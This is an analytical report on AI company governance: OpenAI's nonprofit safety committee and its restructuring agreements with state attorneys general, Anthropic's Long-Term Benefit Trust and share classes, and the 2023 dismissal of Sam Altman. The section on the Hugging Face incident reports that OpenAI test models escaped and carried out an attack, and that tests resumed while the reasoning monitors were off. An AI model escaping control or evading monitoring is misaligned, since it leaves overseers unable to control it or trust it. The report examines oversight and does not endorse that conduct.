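No regulator had demanded this change, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than anything the company agreed to later. But it was easy to undo. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Under that plan, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have run charitable projects and would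 have had no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, were reviewing the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, praised the final structure and acknowledged changing the plan in talks with the states. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for 20 commitments, known as the restructuring agreements.

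OpenAI had a great deal to gain by signing, because the restructuring let it raise money as a more ordinary company and prepare to sell shares to the public. In terms of the earlier model, the benefit *B* was so large that a careless developer would have signed too. OpenAI may also have liked nonprofit control for a reason unrelated to safety. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report that in February 2025 OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover bid by Elon Musk. The agreements are therefore more useful as a restraint on OpenAI than as evidence of its commitment to safety.

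### How the power reaches the company

The chain of authority starts with the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit owns the company's Class N shares, which give that board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. While the nonprofit holds these shares, the company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create new shares that vote on directors.

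The committee is part of the nonprofit's board, so in that role its members owe their duties to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can therefore refuse a release without first replacing the company's directors.

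The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains the main terms.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | Company directors and committee members consider only the mission, never shareholders' financial interests | It doesn't define "safety and security" |
| Halting a release | The committee may require mitigations, up to halting a release, even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it | Nothing obliges the committee to act at any particular point |
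| Approval contract | The committee's approval right matches "current practice" before the restructuring; the attorney general receives the contract and any material amendment | The public need not see it |
| Chair | The chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, may attend all meetings of the company's board, and receives the information that board receives | It sets no conditions for the other members |
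| Resources | The company supplies the staff and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs; the nonprofit's board settles disagreements | The nonprofit has to ask |
| Changes | The attorney general gets advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | The attorney general gets notice, not a vote |

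The rule that directors consider only the mission is the most unusual of these. Unlike directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, OpenAI's may not weigh a risk to the public against a loss to investors. But commercial arguments can be restated as arguments about the mission. Under the agreement, the company follows the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that includes technical leadership. A director who sincerely believes that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals for humanity's sake could conclude that a profitable release also serves the mission.

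### What the attorneys general could do about a breach

California can sue OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, where both sides agreed to settle disputes. The agreement sets no fines, so the state would presumably seek an order requiring OpenAI to comply. California's attorney general also supervises charities with assets in the state, and could act against the nonprofit for neglecting its purpose even if it had not broken any clause of the agreement.

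Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection on condition that OpenAI made similar commitments. Under Delaware law she represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit (in OpenAI's case, all of humanity) and can sue directors who fail in their duties. Soon after the deal she said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

Not For Private Gain argues that either official could, in principle, intervene if the committee let a dangerous model be released for commercial reasons. Such a case would be hard to prove because courts usually leave honest, informed decisions to directors, even when the decisions turn out badly. An attorney general would need evidence that committee members had considered profits or barely examined the risks. The coalition therefore hoped the attorneys general would demand written records made at the time of each important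 decision.

A lawsuit would also come too late to stop most releases. OpenAI can launch a model in a day, and its agreement with California doesn't entitle the attorney general to advance notice. The state therefore relies on the committee to act before a release, although it can correct a breach afterwards.

California has since shown that it is willing to sue. It announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed suit on 16 November. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public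 nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety. California could bring these claims against a company that had signed no agreement, but the suit still makes a threat to enforce the agreement more credible. A court fight over who controls OpenAI could also disrupt its plans to sell shares, which would probably hurt it far more than a fine under SB 53.

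### Two formal delays

When the agreements were new, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". His reason was that the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He overlooked the board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023, but the committee had no public record of stopping anything.

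In May 2026, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. Kolter said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which ended up delaying the model. He also said the committee had met no pushback.

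Kolter testified under oath, so he is unlikely to have invented the delays. But his testimony suited OpenAI, which wanted to show the court that its nonprofit was doing its job. Not For Private Gain found the testimony encouraging, though it noted that outsiders know little about when or why the committee used its powers.

The informal delays may be the more important part of the testimony. If a model can't launch until the committee finishes its review, the committee can delay the launch by asking another question, without having to accuse the company of carelessness or win an argument.

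The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. OpenAI's managers may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that did the company little harm. If the committee asked for a week to wait for test results, a careless developer would accept such a short delay as readily as a careful one. A long delay to a very profitable model while a rival was launching its own would be a better test, but no such case is public.

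### Who sits on the committee, and who works for it

In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain published an assessment of how well OpenAI was keeping the 20 commitments. Its five authors work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. The coalition had opposed the restructuring from the start, arguing in *An Open Letter* that removing nonprofit control would threaten OpenAI's charitable purpose. The assessment is nonetheless fairly restrained. It rates five commitments as kept, including the one on the power to halt releases, and presumes that OpenAI is keeping eight more. It rates three as potentially broken and the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

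The overlap between the two boards is one of its main concerns. At the time the nonprofit had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. The same people therefore help run the company and decide, as directors of the nonprofit, whether to stop it. According to the same source, six of the ten also have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Adam D'Angelo, an original member of the committee, runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that in July OpenAI had added two more executives to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY. Their companies are also OpenAI customers.

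The nonprofit itself has a large financial stake in the company. It received about 26% of the company in the restructuring, then worth some $130 billion, and it will get more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition warned in 2025 that this bonus might bias the committee towards speed. Committee members know about the bonus, though they may not take it into account.

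On 9 September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and to the committee. Christiano helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback while working at OpenAI, then left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model is dangerous. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and that he was not endorsing OpenAI's practices by joining.

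The agreements gave OpenAI until late October to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano took that seat about seven weeks early. California's text specifies a "current" nonprofit director, which could have meant someone already on the board. Delaware's summary calls only for two directors who don't sit on the company's board, so OpenAI's reading that a new appointee qualifies is reasonable. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the first year, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, though it suggests the appointment was a public relations move during the uproar over Hugging Face.

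OpenAI had to fill the seat, but it could have chosen someone less likely to speak out. If the committee ignored Christiano, he could resign and say why, and people in the field would listen. Choosing him is therefore a better sign of good faith than filling the seat was. However, he has only one vote on the board, and nine of its eleven directors also serve the company. Those nine include every member of the committee except him and Kolter.

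The committee's members are also part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking, and by September it still had no chief executive. When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor said that the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The coalition took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had forgotten the nonprofit's oversight role. But Taylor was answering a question about research, and it makes sense to keep the researchers in the company. Still, if the committee depends on those researchers for its information, its evidence for checking the company's managers comes from people who work for them.

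*OpenAI Report Card* says that the agreement requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly. California's text is less direct. It requires the company to provide whatever the nonprofit reasonably needs and lets the nonprofit's board settle any disagreement. If the committee is short of staff, the nonprofit's board could probably get more by asking. The committee may have help that OpenAI has not announced, but if it doesn't, the nonprofit's directors share the blame with the company.

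### What the committee knew about Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved unreleased models in a test, so the committee had no release to halt. But California's agreement also has the committee oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment", and the committee may require mitigations short of a halt.

OpenAI's staff made several decisions that might have interested such a committee. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 7 July, three days after the models had crashed an internal server, OpenAI resumed the tests. The automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on the tests. Not For Private Gain, which collected these details from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports, could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes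 or whether the committee had played any part in the decisions.

It would be unfair to blame the committee for not knowing that OpenAI's models were behind the attack. A board committee doesn't supervise individual tests, and the company's own engineers took about a week to realise this. But one OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and a committee responsible for safety practices ought to have heard about that pattern.

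The committee may not have been entitled to that information. Its chair, Kolter, receives what goes to the company's board, so if managers do not tell the board about a problem, this clause does not ensure that he hears of it. The committee could ask for more, but it would first need to suspect a problem.

The scope of the committee's approval right is also unclear. Read literally, "actions relating to safety and security" would cover hundreds of small decisions a week, more than a part-time committee could approve, so OpenAI must be using a narrower definition in practice. Final reviews before a release evidently count. The public has not seen the contract that determines whether a decision to resume a risky test also counts.

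The coalition rates the duty to consider only the mission as potentially broken because the incident makes it doubt that OpenAI put safety first. This is one of its weaker inferences, because people can make a bad safety decision through haste or ignorance without thinking about shareholders. Emails or minutes showing why staff continued the tests would be much better evidence, and California's investigators can demand them.

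After the incident, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the company's investigation. That is a sensible task for the committee, but it means the committee is partly examining its own oversight. In early September, OpenAI released Astra, which it had just rated Critical in cybersecurity. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, and it evidently didn't block this one. OpenAI has not said what, if anything, the committee asked for before the release.

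### What outsiders get to see

Secrecy makes most of these doubts hard to settle. OpenAI has published neither the approval contract nor the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's powers. Many of the coalition's "presumed compliant" ratings mean only that the coalition found no sign of a breach. CalMatters asked OpenAI what would protect the nonprofit's independence, but OpenAI did not reply (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). TechCrunch later asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety after the summer's incidents and also got no answer.

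California's attorney general is better informed. He is entitled to the approval contract, to quarterly meetings with senior managers and to twice-yearly meetings with members of the nonprofit's board. He might therefore learn of a breach that the public doesn't know about, and he can sue. But an outsider judging OpenAI has to trust that he is reading the documents and would object to a bad one.

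The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. The first anniversary of the restructuring was 28 October 2026. OpenAI had not published a report by September, and it is unclear whether it has since. The agreement doesn't require the report to mention the committee. Outsiders would learn more from a list of the releases the committee had delayed, with the length of each delay and the reason, than from anything now public. OpenAI could remove sensitive technical details before publishing the list.

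### How OpenAI could weaken the committee

OpenAI cannot cancel its agreement with California on its own, because the agreement ends only if both sides consent. This is an improvement on September 2024, when the board could have withdrawn the committee's powers by passing another resolution. A later California attorney general could agree to release the company, though its commitments to Delaware would remain.

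There are also ways to weaken the committee without an open breach. The nonprofit's board can change the committee's members, and the notice clause covers only material changes to the committee's authority. OpenAI can amend the approval contract as long as it promptly sends material amendments to the attorney general, who may not see them until after they have taken effect. It can also interpret "safety and security" narrowly without amending the contract. Most of these steps would require only the cooperation of directors who also serve the company.

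The nonprofit's board can also choose to give up its Class N shares, but it would then lose its guaranteed control over the company's directors and its approval rights over the company's charter. The clauses on the committee don't depend on those shares, so the power to halt a release would formally survive, but it would be weaker in practice if the company's board no longer answered to the nonprofit.

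A public offering will put more pressure on these arrangements. AP (2026) reported that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June, and its finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will remain in force after the offering. The offering could at least make the arrangement easier to inspect, because US securities rules require companies to file material contracts, and this one may qualify.

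New investors would also gain some influence over the company's directors. Shareholders can remove a company director by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and every shareholder votes, removing a director without the nonprofit's support would have required about 90% of all other shares while the nonprofit held 26%. The coalition estimates that OpenAI's fundraising in March 2026 may have cut the nonprofit's stake to 22.3%, which would lower the requirement to 86%. If the stake fell to 15%, the other shareholders would need 78% of their shares.

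Only the nonprofit appoints directors, so investors could not choose the replacements. They also could not remove anyone from the nonprofit's board or the committee. But a director who blocked a lucrative release in the committee could lose their seat on the company's board for doing so, and nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors hold such a seat.

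## Anthropic's trust and its power to choose directors

Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2020 and later built a different kind of outside control into their own company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can choose most of Anthropic's directors, who supervise the managers who run releases. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trust cannot halt a release. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and gave its founders a new block of votes, which affects how secure the trust's power is.

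### One share, four directors

The trust owns a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the offering, this share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the authorised directors, four of the seven. The share pays nothing and has no vote on other matters put to shareholders generally. Popular AI (2026), citing the same filing in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trustees also have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

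Suppose the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they thought dangerous. They could not order the company to stop, but they could urge their four directors to vote against the release and replace them if they refused. The new directors could then outvote the other three and instruct the chief executive to stop the release, or dismiss him. These steps take time, and the model might be released first. The trustees also can't dictate how a director votes, because every director's legal duties are to the company and its shareholders, regardless of who elected that director.

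In other ways the power to choose directors is broader than a veto. OpenAI's committee is limited to "safety and security", whereas a board majority can deal with anything, including how much to spend on safety research and who runs the company. But the trustees have to judge in advance how someone will behave in a crisis that may be years away. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, is quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describing "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He was speaking of the trustees, but the description could also apply to the directors they pick.

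It is also unclear whether managers would bring a release to the board. Stokel-Walker found no obvious answer in the prospectus, and Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that managers defer to the board on such a decision. The board has a safety and risk committee, which is Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's committee, but if Frazier is right, managers have no explicit duty to bring a release to it. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the committee's members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

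### What the law asks of Anthropic's directors

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its purpose under its charter is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the "long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance that purpose with the interests of shareholders and of anyone the company's conduct materially affects.

This duty permits directors to give up profit for safety, which protects them if an investor complains, but it rarely requires them to do so. Under Delaware law, a balancing decision satisfies the duty if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not decide in a way that no sensible person would approve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so someone harmed by a release could not sue the directors under this duty. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue need shares worth $2 million, or 2% of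 the company if that is less.

The directors the trust elects have the same duty as the other three directors. When they make safety decisions, they may therefore consider losses to investors, which OpenAI's directors may not do. Even the trustees are supposed to consider profit. John Morley, a law professor who helped design the trust, wrote that they must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission.

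Anthropic can also change the purpose in its charter. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version gave the purpose as developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions use the present wording. The newer text is arguably better suited to a company worried about catastrophe. But a purpose that the company has already rewritten once is a weak restraint unless someone defends it, and Anthropic created the trust to do that.

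### Slow to fill the seats

Anthropic gave the trust its power in steps. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account of the design by its lawyers, describes a five-member board on which the trust would elect one director, then two, then three. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the steps depended on time and on how much money the company had raised. The trust would gain its majority in May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the date moved up to November 2024.

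The trustees were due to elect their first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Directors they had chosen became a majority only in April 2026, when the trustees elected Narasimhan to a board that had by then grown to seven. Kreps resigned a month later. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that his seat was still empty on 7 October.

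With one seat empty, the trust had three directors and shareholders had three. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. The trust held a majority for less than two of the first 23 months after it gained the right to one. The prospectus describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes empty seats.

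The trustees could have filled the seat at any time, so in an emergency they might have restored their majority within days if they had a candidate ready. Finding a qualified director without a conflict of interest is also hard, because so many companies now buy from Anthropic or compete with it. But the trustees left the decisive seat empty for more than four months, which suggests they did not expect to need it soon.

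### Who the trustees are

The trust has seats for five financially disinterested trustees, and the founders helped select the first ones. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so in principle neither managers nor investors can remove a troublesome trustee.

In October 2026, the trust had four members and one empty seat. Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other members as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, joined in January 2026 and had left by October. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's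 safety committee, was a trustee until April 2024. By June 2024, the trust had not replaced him or a colleague who had left in December 2023.

The trust's four members are eminent and don't depend on Anthropic for their careers, which should make them hard to intimidate. But none made their name in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If its members can't assess a technical argument that a model is safe, they will have to rely on someone who can, and most of the people best placed to advise them work for Anthropic.

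### Signs of influence

Besides choosing directors, the trustees advise the board and managers. The board must consult them on changes to the safety policy, but it doesn't have to accept their objections. Anthropic deleted its commitment to pause in February 2026, whatever the trustees said about it.

The best-known example of the trustees' possible influence is the release of Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic limited access to the model, and trustees reportedly encouraged it to do so, which suggests that managers discuss important releases with them. But this is poor evidence of the trustees' power, because the managers also favoured the limited release. Only a disagreement between trustees and managers would show whose view prevails, and none is public.

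The trust may also be able to block important decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says that it can, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. This may refer to the trust's rights to advance notice. Before the offering, as loops describes, Anthropic had to notify the trust before it transferred a sufficiently capable model to someone else or before a majority of its shares changed hands. The 2024 charter set the notice period for a share transfer at five days.

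The warning presumably exists so that the trust can act through its directors before the deal closes. To block a sale this way, the trustees would have to notice the danger, agree on a response and have a working majority on the board, all within a few days. Between May and October 2026, they would first have had to find a fourth director.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its charter now divides them into five classes.

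| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of three directors | No |
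| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | One share, held by the trust | The election and removal of four directors | No |

The founders' Class F share is new. The founders own little of the company for people who run it. In August a person close to Anthropic put Amodei's stake at about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Lichtenberg reports that a fund Anthropic has set up for public benefit has 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company. Each of the seven founders holds about 240 million Class A shares, so together they own roughly a tenth. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many shares they give away or Anthropic issues.

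A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four people can settle any ordinary shareholder vote. If no majority of them can agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the public investors decide. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report, lists the ways a founder can lose their place in the group, including leaving Anthropic and selling too many shares. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the three directors, but the board would split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so replacing all three might take an investor years.

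The trust's share does not expire. While the founders stay, they and the trust divide the board between them, and after they leave, the trust will be the most powerful party in the company. Until then, public investors have almost no power. The prospectus warns them that their votes generally won't affect the outcome.

Because the trust alone elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which is exempt from some rules for listed companies, including the requirement to have an independent committee nominate directors. According to KSL, Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on its nominating committee. The committee cannot elect the trust's four directors, but a founder now has a formal role in the company's search for candidates.

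### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post by AI Lab Watch, reported the required majorities from the charter the company had filed with Delaware. Changing the trust's powers required one of two shareholder votes. Both became harder to win in November 2025, a year after the trust gained the right to choose a majority of the directors.

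| Type of vote | Until November 2025 | After November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by three groups | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred shares and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
| One combined vote | 75% of all voting power | 85% of all voting power |

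The trust's share did not count in either vote. But 75% of the board also had to agree, which gave the trust some protection. On a board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the trust's three. On a board of seven, it would mean six, including at least three of the trust's four. Since the trustees can remove their directors, such a condition comes close to requiring the trust's consent.

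Anthropic amended the charter in September 2026. loops found no clause in that version that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's agreement as well as large majorities of several classes. This looks like a stronger guarantee than the 2024 rules, but loops presumed that the trust agreement, which governs the trust itself, let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Anthropic had not published that agreement, nor a voting agreement that apparently includes the trust as a party and might restrict whom it can appoint.

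The public offering then changed the rules again. The old vote by groups counted Series A and other preferred shares, but none of the five current classes is preferred stock, so the vote could not continue as written. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. That would help explain why Anthropic issued Class E shares, which give employees a vote on only a few matters, described by Popular AI as specified protections. Stokel-Walker describes a harder process, in which any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from various parties.

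The two accounts are compatible if the founders and the employees are among those parties. The difficulty then depends on how many employees must agree and whether the board must too. If the directors still had a say like the one in the 2024 charter, the trustees could resist by replacing any of their directors who sided with the founders. If agreement from the founders and a bare majority of employees were enough, the trustees could do little except argue their case to the employees.

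The 85% figure comes from the earlier charter and shouldn't be read as the current rule. If it applied to today's general votes, the founders, with 50.1%, would need about 70% of the remaining votes to remove the trust. Everyone else combined would have only 49.9%, so they could never remove it without the founders. Mowshowitz also reads the arrangement as requiring the founders' support to overrule the trust. Anthropic has therefore protected the trust well against outside investors, but much less well against the people who run the company.

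### Does the override make the trust weak?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected to the original design because Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The override could matter even if stockholders never used it. Trustees who know they can lose their powers have a reason to avoid a fight with stockholders, and may appoint directors whom everyone finds acceptable. If years passed without conflict, an outsider could not tell whether stockholders respected the trust's authority or the trust had simply avoided opposing them.

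The lawyers who designed the trust saw the override as a way to protect stockholders from the trustees. Trustees who choose their own successors, own no shares and answer to nobody could just as easily wreck a company through incompetence as restrain it wisely. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, argues in *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits* (2026) that directors with a mission but no accountability endanger investors without necessarily helping humanity. An override reassures people who share this worry. Without one, early investors might have refused to invest or demanded that Anthropic drop the trust.

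This argument has some merit, since investors who can't change an arrangement legally may try to defeat it in other ways, such as by suing or by moving their money and the staff to a rival. AI Lab Watch, which had raised the concern that the trust might be powerless, later thought the 2024 voting thresholds were probably reasonable. It had also been alarmed by a clause that lets the company and certain long-term stockholders enforce the trust agreement, but it learned that the clause was apparently normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke their own rules.

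But the argument about investors fits the 2023 arrangement better than the present one. If Mowshowitz is right, the override now belongs to founders and employees, and the public bought shares in a company expected to be worth $1.5 trillion with almost no say in it. By 2026, Anthropic evidently did not need to offer investors a way to remove the trust, so the founders' ability to overrule the trustees needs a different justification. Before the filing, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported on a paper by Fried and a colleague, but the structure Anthropic later adopted does not seem to give Wall Street a veto.

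One possible reason to require the employees' consent is that the trustees might be wrong, or come under the influence of a government or a rival, and the founders and staff know the mission best. Schelling would have recognised another advantage, which is that thousands of people are harder to buy off than one. But most of Anthropic's employees own shares in the company, and they may be loyal to the founders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, most of its employees took his side. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than most, but in a dispute with the trust they would probably hear that the founders understood the risks better than four or five part-time outsiders did.

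### What the trust reveals about Anthropic

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, although no regulator required it, at a time when the company was raising money and investors had good reason to resist. It has kept the trust through a public offering, though simpler structures were available. This makes the trust better evidence of the founders' intentions than the agreements OpenAI signed to get its restructuring approved. In particular, it shows that Anthropic's founders were serious about keeping investors from taking control of the company's mission.

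The trust is weaker evidence that the founders wanted anyone to restrain them. They helped pick the first trustees, they elect three directors, and they have a part in any attempt to overrule the trust. A careless founder who expected to win over the employees would give up little by accepting these terms. Even a founder who wasn't greedy could sincerely use Anthropic's argument for dropping its commitment to pause against a trust that tried to stop a release.

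Nothing obliges the trustees to act at any particular point, either. OpenAI's committee must at least form a view in a final review before each release. The trustees can remove a director for approving a dangerous model, but no test result or incident requires them even to consider it. Whether the limit ever applies therefore depends almost entirely on their attention and courage.

If the trustees did use their power, outsiders would soon know, because a listed American company must report within four business days when a director leaves or joins. The founders could not quietly reverse the trustees' decision, either. By contrast, OpenAI's committee can delay a model for months without the public learning of it. But Anthropic's trustees could still give a private warning, or decide to keep silent, without any such report.

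## What happened when overseers used their power

Neither OpenAI's safety committee nor Anthropic's trust has publicly fought the company it oversees, but two other boards have, and each was weaker after using its legal powers. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, but within days they had agreed to take him back and most of them were leaving. In 2021 the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, tried to end sales in Israeli-controlled territory, and the company's owner, Unilever, responded by making those sales permanent.

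### The dismissal of Sam Altman

To raise money, OpenAI's nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and kept control of it. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, did not answer to investors and could dismiss the chief executive. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes a notice advising investors to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft still committed up to $13 billion for 49% of the subsidiary, without a seat on the board.

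Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman in a video call and removed Brockman as chair. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

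Brockman quit the same day. Microsoft, which had learned of the decision only minutes in advance, joined Thrive Capital and other investors in pressing for Altman's return. According to Fried and Reiter, one OpenAI executive told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. A director answered that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission". On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission.

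Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that Microsoft had also prepared to hire much of OpenAI's staff. The American Bazaar reports that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary to employ them. On Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever testified in 2026 that otherwise "the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*).

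On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new members, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. While negotiating his return, Altman had asked Microsoft executives for their views on possible directors, according to GeekWire. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions. It had the legal right to do so, but that would have been difficult when it stood to lose nine-tenths of OpenAI's staff to Microsoft.

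### What the review and the trial established

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and it interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old directors had acted within their broad discretion and stated their reasons accurately, but Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. They had moved fast and did not warn important parties, make a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to answer their concerns, and they had not expected to destabilise the company.

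The summary attributes the dismissal to a loss of trust and rules out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes. OpenAI did not publish the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024). The committee that commissioned it consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal to bring Altman back. Several of the findings favour the old directors, so they are not a whitewash, but outsiders can't check them against the evidence.

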